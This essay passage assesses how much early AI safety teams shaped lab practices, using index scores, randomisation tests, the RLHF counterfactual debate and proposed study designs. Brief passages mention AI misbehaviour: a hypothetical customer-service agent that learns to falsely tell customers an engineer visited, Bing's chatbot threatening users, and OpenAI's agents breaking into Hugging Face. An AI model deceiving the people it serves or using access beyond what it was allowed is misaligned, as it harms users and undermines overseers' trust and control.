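Total influence is now the difference between how the early-team labs behave and how they would have behaved in the world without early safety teams. It includes what these labs learned from one another, as when Google DeepMind wrote a safety framework after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The selection effect is the difference between the early-team labs and the comparison labs in that world, so we can't measure it from how the comparison labs behave today. Spillover is how much better the comparison labs behave than they would have in that world.

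Spillover makes the comparison understate the early safety teams' influence. The more successfully those teams persuaded other labs to adopt their practices, the smaller the gap between the two groups of labs becomes. If every comparison lab had copied every practice at once, the gap would have vanished and the teams would have appeared to have no influence.

Vaccine researchers deal with this by comparing separate populations. In an example from *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases*, some people in one town get a vaccine and nobody in another town does. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within the first town gives the direct effect. Comparing the unvaccinated people of the two towns gives the indirect effect, which is the protection people get from their neighbours' vaccinations. Comparing OpenAI with Meta is like the comparison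 within the first town. Measuring the indirect effect would require a second AI industry that had no contact with the first, because the method described in *Designs for Vaccine Studies* assumes that people affect one another only within groups.

China has the closest thing to a separate AI industry, but its developers read American papers, train their models on the outputs of American models and sell in Europe. Their record therefore gives only a rough idea of how AI would develop with little influence from the early safety teams.

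It would help to know whether the gap overstates or understates a safety team's influence. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that the illnesses a vaccine prevents directly are a lower limit on all the illnesses it prevents, provided that the indirect effect isn't negative. Similarly, a safety team's effect on its own lab is a lower limit on its whole influence, provided that its effect on other labs wasn't harmful. That condition probably holds for tests and system cards, which other companies could reuse. It is less certain to hold for attitudes, since both Mistral's chief executive and Mark Zuckerberg have reacted against the safety researchers' warnings.

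### A worked estimate

The formula can be applied to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 scores. The early-team labs average 2.32 points and the other six labs average 0.75, a gap of 1.56 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

With so few labs, the Fisher randomisation test, which Ding's textbook covers, is a sensible way to check whether a gap that large could be luck. We suppose that safety teams made no difference, so that every lab would have got the same score with or without one. We then assign three "early team" labels at random among the nine labs and see how often the gap is at least as large as the real one, 1.56. Of the 84 possible assignments, only the real one gives a gap that large, because the early-team labs hold the top three places. If safety teams made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would therefore be 1 in 84, or about 1.2%.

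Without the three Chinese firms, which work under different laws, the comparison labs average 0.77 and the gap is 1.55. There are 20 ways to pick three labs from six, and again only one gives so large a gap, so a random choice would produce it 5% of the time. That is the lowest probability possible when comparing three labs with three, and it would be the same if each early-team lab had outscored every other lab by only a hundredth of a point.

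Both figures also treat the nine labs as independent, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought their approach to safety with them. If we count the two companies as one case, there are 28 ways to choose two cases from eight, and the chance rises to 3.6%. If we also leave out the Chinese firms, it rises to 10%.

Even a probability of 1 in 84 would not show that the teams caused the gap. The test assumes that labs were assigned early safety teams at random, but founders chose whether to have them. A low probability makes luck an unlikely explanation but does not rule out other explanations. The three labs with early teams also make the strongest models, so testing whether the leaders in capability score higher on safety would give the same 1 in 84. The test is also somewhat circular, since people ask about early safety teams partly because these three labs already had a reputation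 for taking safety seriously.

Two invented histories show how little we can conclude about cause and effect from the gap. The first and third rows of the table are real averages, and the second and fourth are made up.

| | If the teams mattered most | If the founders mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Early-team labs today | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| The same labs in a world without early teams | 0.90 | 1.70 |
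| Comparison labs today | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same labs in a world without early teams | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Total influence on the early-team labs | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| Selection effect | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spillover to the comparison labs | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gap | 1.57 | 1.57 |

(The gap is 1.57 here because the averages are rounded.) The teams' influence on their own labs is more than twice as large in one history as in the other, and their influence on everyone else is seven times as large. We could not determine from any score in the index which history is closer to the truth.

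We can reduce the selection effect by comparing labs that are more alike. Meta and Alibaba, unlike the start-ups of 2023, had the years and the money to build an early team. The gap between the labs that had early teams and those two is 1.22. Google DeepMind and Meta both belong to huge American advertising companies, and the gap between them is 0.69, less than half the original figure. A single pair of companies is very weak evidence, since any peculiarity of either one affects the whole result. Still, the gap shrinks as the labs become more similar, as we would expect if selection accounted for a good part of it.

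### Which way each bias pushes

| Source of bias | How it works | Effect on the gap as a measure of the teams' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Comparison labs reuse tests, frameworks and legal rules that began at the early-team labs | Understates it |
| Founders who already worried | The same people chose both the teams and the practices | Overstates it |
| Grading criteria | Reviewers grade some practices that the early-team labs devised | Overstates it |
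| Size | Meta could afford far more safety work than Anthropic, and Mistral far less | Either |
| Distance from the frontier | Weaker models need fewer tests, but leaders have more to lose by slowing down | Either |
| Open weights | Models score worse without the developer's filters, but official worry about open weights pushed Meta to run its weapons studies | Either |
| National law | Chinese rules force companies to test chatbots, but the results go to the regulator and not the public | Either |

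The most serious problem with the comparison is that the founders' own views may explain the gap. DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders were worried about advanced AI before they hired anyone to work on it, and Anthropic's founders were themselves safety researchers. If they would have asked for much the same practices without a separate team, the gap between labs with and without early safety teams would be large even though the teams had almost no effect. The record of xAI under Musk, who also cofounded OpenAI, is some evidence against this, but xAI is only one lab.

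How much this matters depends on who is asking. Someone deciding whether to join a safety team wants to know what the team adds beyond the founders' views. Someone asking about the early safety researchers as a movement might count the founders' views as part of the movement's influence, since Musk and others had read and publicly recommended the researchers' books.

There are too few labs to control for distance from the frontier by comparing only those with equally strong models. Doing so could also remove some of the influence we want to measure, because early safety teams may have helped their labs reach the frontier. Safety researchers' work on human feedback helped make ChatGPT a success, and some of the same people worked on GPT-3.

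### Whether, how soon and how seriously

The teams may have influenced whether a lab adopted a practice, when it did so, and whether it followed the practice closely or only on paper. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same practice, and for safety frameworks the evidence changes considerably from one question to the next. The last column of this table uses the same random labelling as before.

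| Question | What the record shows | Random labellings that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lab have a published framework? | All 3 early-team labs and 2 of the other 6 | 10 of 84 |
| How soon did it publish one? | The early-team labs were the first three of the nine | 1 of 84 |
| How strong is it? | Among the five labs with one, SaferAI's 2025 scores average 29% for the early-team labs and 18.5% for Meta and xAI | 2 of 10 |

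The evidence is strong on timing and rather weak on the other two questions. Labs with teams would all have frameworks by luck about 12% of the time. On strength, Anthropic and OpenAI with Meta in place of Google DeepMind would have made a slightly better trio than the actual one. (Counting the four labs without a framework as zeros would turn 2 in 10 into 2 in 84, but only by mixing up whether a framework exists with how good it is.)

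The answer to "whether" also depends on the date of the comparison. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so a comparison made in 2030 may show that every Western lab has one, with no gap between them, even if the law took its form because of the early teams.

xAI published its first model card 29 months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card. That gap measures how far xAI lagged behind OpenAI, not how much earlier the industry began reporting because of OpenAI's safety staff. The second figure depends on when someone else would have published the first such report. If xAI was copying, it might have taken much longer than 29 months without an example. The safety staff might have brought the practice forward by only a few months if Google or Meta had been about to publish something similar.

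How seriously a lab takes a practice is the hardest thing to grade. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on observable, documentable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Yet seriousness is probably where a company's own safety team makes the most difference. A company can quickly adopt a framework from a template, but the template doesn't provide someone who will notice a strange test result and argue with the chief executive about it. Seriousness should therefore spread between companies less than documents do, so if it could be measured well, spillover would distort the gap between companies with and without early safety teams less. Selection would still distort that gap, since a worried founder will presumably listen to such arguments more readily.

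### A world without early safety researchers anywhere

The larger claim is that without early safety researchers at any lab, the industry would have lacked its safety norms or adopted them later. Comparing labs can't test this directly, because every lab in the record exists in a world where some labs had those researchers. People who work on AI risk have argued about the claim for years, mostly on online forums and mostly from informed guesses.

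In one scenario from those forums, nobody outside science fiction took human-level AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Investment grows more slowly. Around 2021, cloud companies start selling language models as one more service and leave customers to stop them from being rude. Companies have little interest in training models on people's preferences, because it costs more than a list of banned words. In 2025 a telephone company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell people, falsely, that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, software vendors sell monitoring dashboards, and regulators write rules for one kind of accident at a time. By the time companies discover how capable larger models are, they have far better chips to train them on. Progress is then very fast, and hardly anyone checks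 whether the models deceive their owners.

The scenario's author concedes that a story is not evidence, and offers it as a warning against assuming that a world without safety researchers would have been slower and therefore safer. The warning is reasonable, because slower development is not necessarily safer. The scenario helps much less in working out what safety researchers contributed, because it removes three of the main AI companies along with the people who worried about safety. The author also defends the scenario by pointing to how differently companies founded with safety in mind have behaved from the rest. This is the same comparison between groups, with the same problems, and it comes from a world that had safety researchers.

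Another participant in the debate expected that the world would look much more like today's without Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the two writers who did most to popularise the dangers of superintelligence, or anyone like them. AI might be six months to a year behind, with less attention to doom and less work on alignment. The idea of thinking machines was already widespread, from introductory philosophy classes to films about robot takeovers, and engineers would have wanted better chatbots anyway.

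#### The argument over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-argued case because Christiano, who did most to start it, has tried to estimate his own influence. He worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He hoped to show that it could work and to get people to study its flaws. He also thought it increasingly certain over time that others would have used the method anyway.

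Critics objected that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have done it anyway, and helped to set off a commercial race if they would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect any work has in most of science. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

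Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the method mattered much more. He argued that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly in using human feedback, that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up the same process, and that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be right, but pointed out that it was 2–5% of Habryka's estimate of total investment, enough to speed up AI development by a week or two. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped it up by one to four weeks in total.

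The two also disagreed about whether another training method would have worked nearly as well. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two versions of its model, one trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly and one trained with the full method. Christiano cited comparisons that found a modest difference between them. However, the versions may also have differed in their training data, so the comparisons can't show exactly how much the full method contributed. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it on examples alone and that the result was commercially unviable, but his account of the training relied on an outsider's guess.

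Christiano also thought someone else at OpenAI would probably have used human feedback. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he credited ChatGPT to a team under OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who he thought would have used human feedback or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety, which makes him a poor example of what people without that motive would have done.

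The credit and the blame that safety researchers deserve both depend on how much sooner the method arrived because of them. If they brought it forward by years, they deserve a lot of credit for better-behaved chatbots and a share of the responsibility for the race that followed, but they deserve little of either if the difference was only weeks.

#### The charge that safety researchers sped up the race

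A harsher criticism is that early safety researchers helped scale up language models. Dario Amodei oversaw safety work at OpenAI and also co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several others who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued for building a much larger model as fast as possible and then holding it back to give OpenAI time to make it safe. He wanted to use all 10,000 advanced chips in a computer that Microsoft was about to supply. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently sooner than he had intended.

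Hao also reports that the leaders of Google, Meta and the big Chinese companies did not commit fully to large language models until ChatGPT had shown that they would sell. Critics conclude that without this group of safety researchers, the race would have started years later. Their opponents reply that a delay might not have helped, because chips would have kept improving and progress could have been more sudden once somebody trained a large model. Christiano thinks in hindsight that this danger was real. Critics answer that OpenAI's demand for chips also led manufacturers to make more of them, and that any company that wanted to move fast could use the same excuse.

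The guesses in this debate range from days to years, partly because they remove different things from history:

| What the guess removes | How much later AI would be | Who made the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | Six months to a year | A forum participant |
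| OpenAI as a whole | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | A critic of Anthropic |

These figures are compatible. A company can matter a great deal even if each of its employees was replaceable, because removing the company removes all of them at once. The figures at the top of the table are the relevant ones for a person deciding whether to take one job, while a historian of the whole movement would use those at the bottom.

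If the critics are right, the early safety researchers had a lot of influence and some of it was harmful. The comparison between labs could not detect this harm, because every lab in the index is in the same race.

#### Would customers and regulators have asked for the same things?

The opposite view is that safety researchers changed little, because anyone selling an AI product needs it to be reliable, and governments would have insisted on safety anyway. Sceptics add that popular films warned about murderous machines decades before anyone founded a safety institute. Defenders of the safety movement reply that it produced government AI safety institutes with better staff, independent testers such as METR, and research that started earlier than it otherwise would have. The sceptics can fairly answer that these are means to safety, and that citing them assumes they work and nobody else would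 have provided them.

The comparison labs' record supports the sceptics on everyday harms. Every comparison lab adopted training with human feedback without being told to, and embarrassments like Microsoft's over Bing would have taught companies to control their chatbots even if nobody had thought about it beforehand.

It is harder to tell what regulators would have done without safety researchers' influence, but there are two hints. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. China's first chatbot rules, described earlier, led to tests of what chatbots say, not of catastrophic risks. Both suggest that officials would have regulated AI as a consumer product or a publisher, and would have addressed catastrophic risks later. Neither case is clear evidence, though. The Chinese government had its own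 political reasons for caring about what chatbots say, and its technical standard did mention longer-term dangers that safety researchers had spent years publicising.

Without early safety teams, scandals might have pushed developers to adopt safety practices. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House got six companies to sign an accord in only about ten weeks. So governments can react quickly once a new danger has caused damage. But a quick reaction helps little when the first incident could be a catastrophe, and the early safety teams worked on dangers of that kind.

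### Designs that would do better

Following companies over time helps with the selection effect, because each company is compared with its earlier self. Meta is an early example. It acquired specialist safety staff in mid-2025, and its score rose by 0.22 points between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. The scores of the other four comparison labs graded both times fell by 0.36 on average, so Meta improved by nearly 0.6 points relative to them. xAI faced the same new Californian law as Meta and its score fell by 0.52, so the law alone can't explain Meta's rise. But Meta's new staff had arrived before the winter edition, Meta also launched a much more capable model between the two editions, and a single company can improve for many reasons.

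#### Before and after the accord

The White House accord offers a better chance, since its six signatories have promised to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reports. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are the three without an early safety team. Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models and have published safety frameworks, but they are not among the signatories. A researcher could:

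1. record, before the deadline, how many safety staff each of the five companies has, which tests it runs, and how long after each release it publishes the results;
2. measure the same things a year later;
3. subtract the average change at Microsoft and Amazon from the average change at the other three.

SpaceX would be the most interesting case because it starts almost from nothing, whereas Meta may only need to rename its existing safety group. The Future of Life Institute's index, which comes out twice a year with most of its indicators unchanged, could supply part of the data. Its company survey has 35 questions, nine of them about safety practices, frameworks and teams. It would also help to remove company names from the documents before grading, so that graders' opinions of the companies could not affect the result.

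Two problems will remain even with careful measurement. Stan's table of the deadlines shows that the accord's external auditors and minimum standards arrive at about the same time as the teams, so an improvement at SpaceX could come from the auditor rather than the team. The pledges are also voluntary, so the companies that put real effort into their new teams may be those that would have improved anyway.

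Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what a new team adds in an industry that already has system cards, frameworks and nonprofit testers, not the effect the first teams had before any of these existed. For someone choosing a job in 2027, though, the value of a new team is more useful to know.

#### Documents and interviews

Internal documents could show what public records can't, such as who first proposed a test, who opposed it, and what the release plan looked like before and after the safety staff commented. A message from a Meta lawyer asking for a framework "like Anthropic's" would be better evidence of influence than any number of similar paragraphs in the published versions. Drafts that never mentioned other companies would be similarly strong evidence against influence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some documents like these public, but lawsuits mostly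 produce documents about failures, which would make any company look bad.

Interviews could help show where companies got their safety practices. Safety researchers are probably the least reliable people to ask, because most people overestimate their own importance. Product managers and lawyers at the comparison labs would be more reliable, as they have no reason to flatter a rival's safety team. An interviewer should ask them where they got the idea for a practice before mentioning any other company. Asking which practices they considered and rejected would be just as useful, since the public record contains only the ones companies adopted.

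#### When safety staff leave

If a safety team matters, safety practices should get worse when it leaves. OpenAI has lost important safety staff at least twice. After the founders of Anthropic left, OpenAI still had outside experts test GPT-4 and published its system card. After it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI added the clause about competitors to its framework, but it also came to lead the index's risk assessment domain because of its wide range of tests and outside testers. This mixed record suggests that practices can outlast the people who introduced them, at least where other safety staff remain.

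Departures are difficult evidence to interpret because people often leave after a company has already changed. If safety researchers resign in protest at a rushed product and the next product is also rushed, the earlier change may have caused both the resignations and the second rush. Economists who study scientists avoid this problem by looking at unexpected deaths, which are unrelated to the quality of the work. For AI labs, the closest equivalent would be researchers who left for family reasons or because a rival made them an enormous offer. A study should then look for changes in things that depend on daily judgement, such as how often the company delays a release or drops a test without announcing it. Published policies are a poor guide because they stay on the website after the people who wrote them have left.
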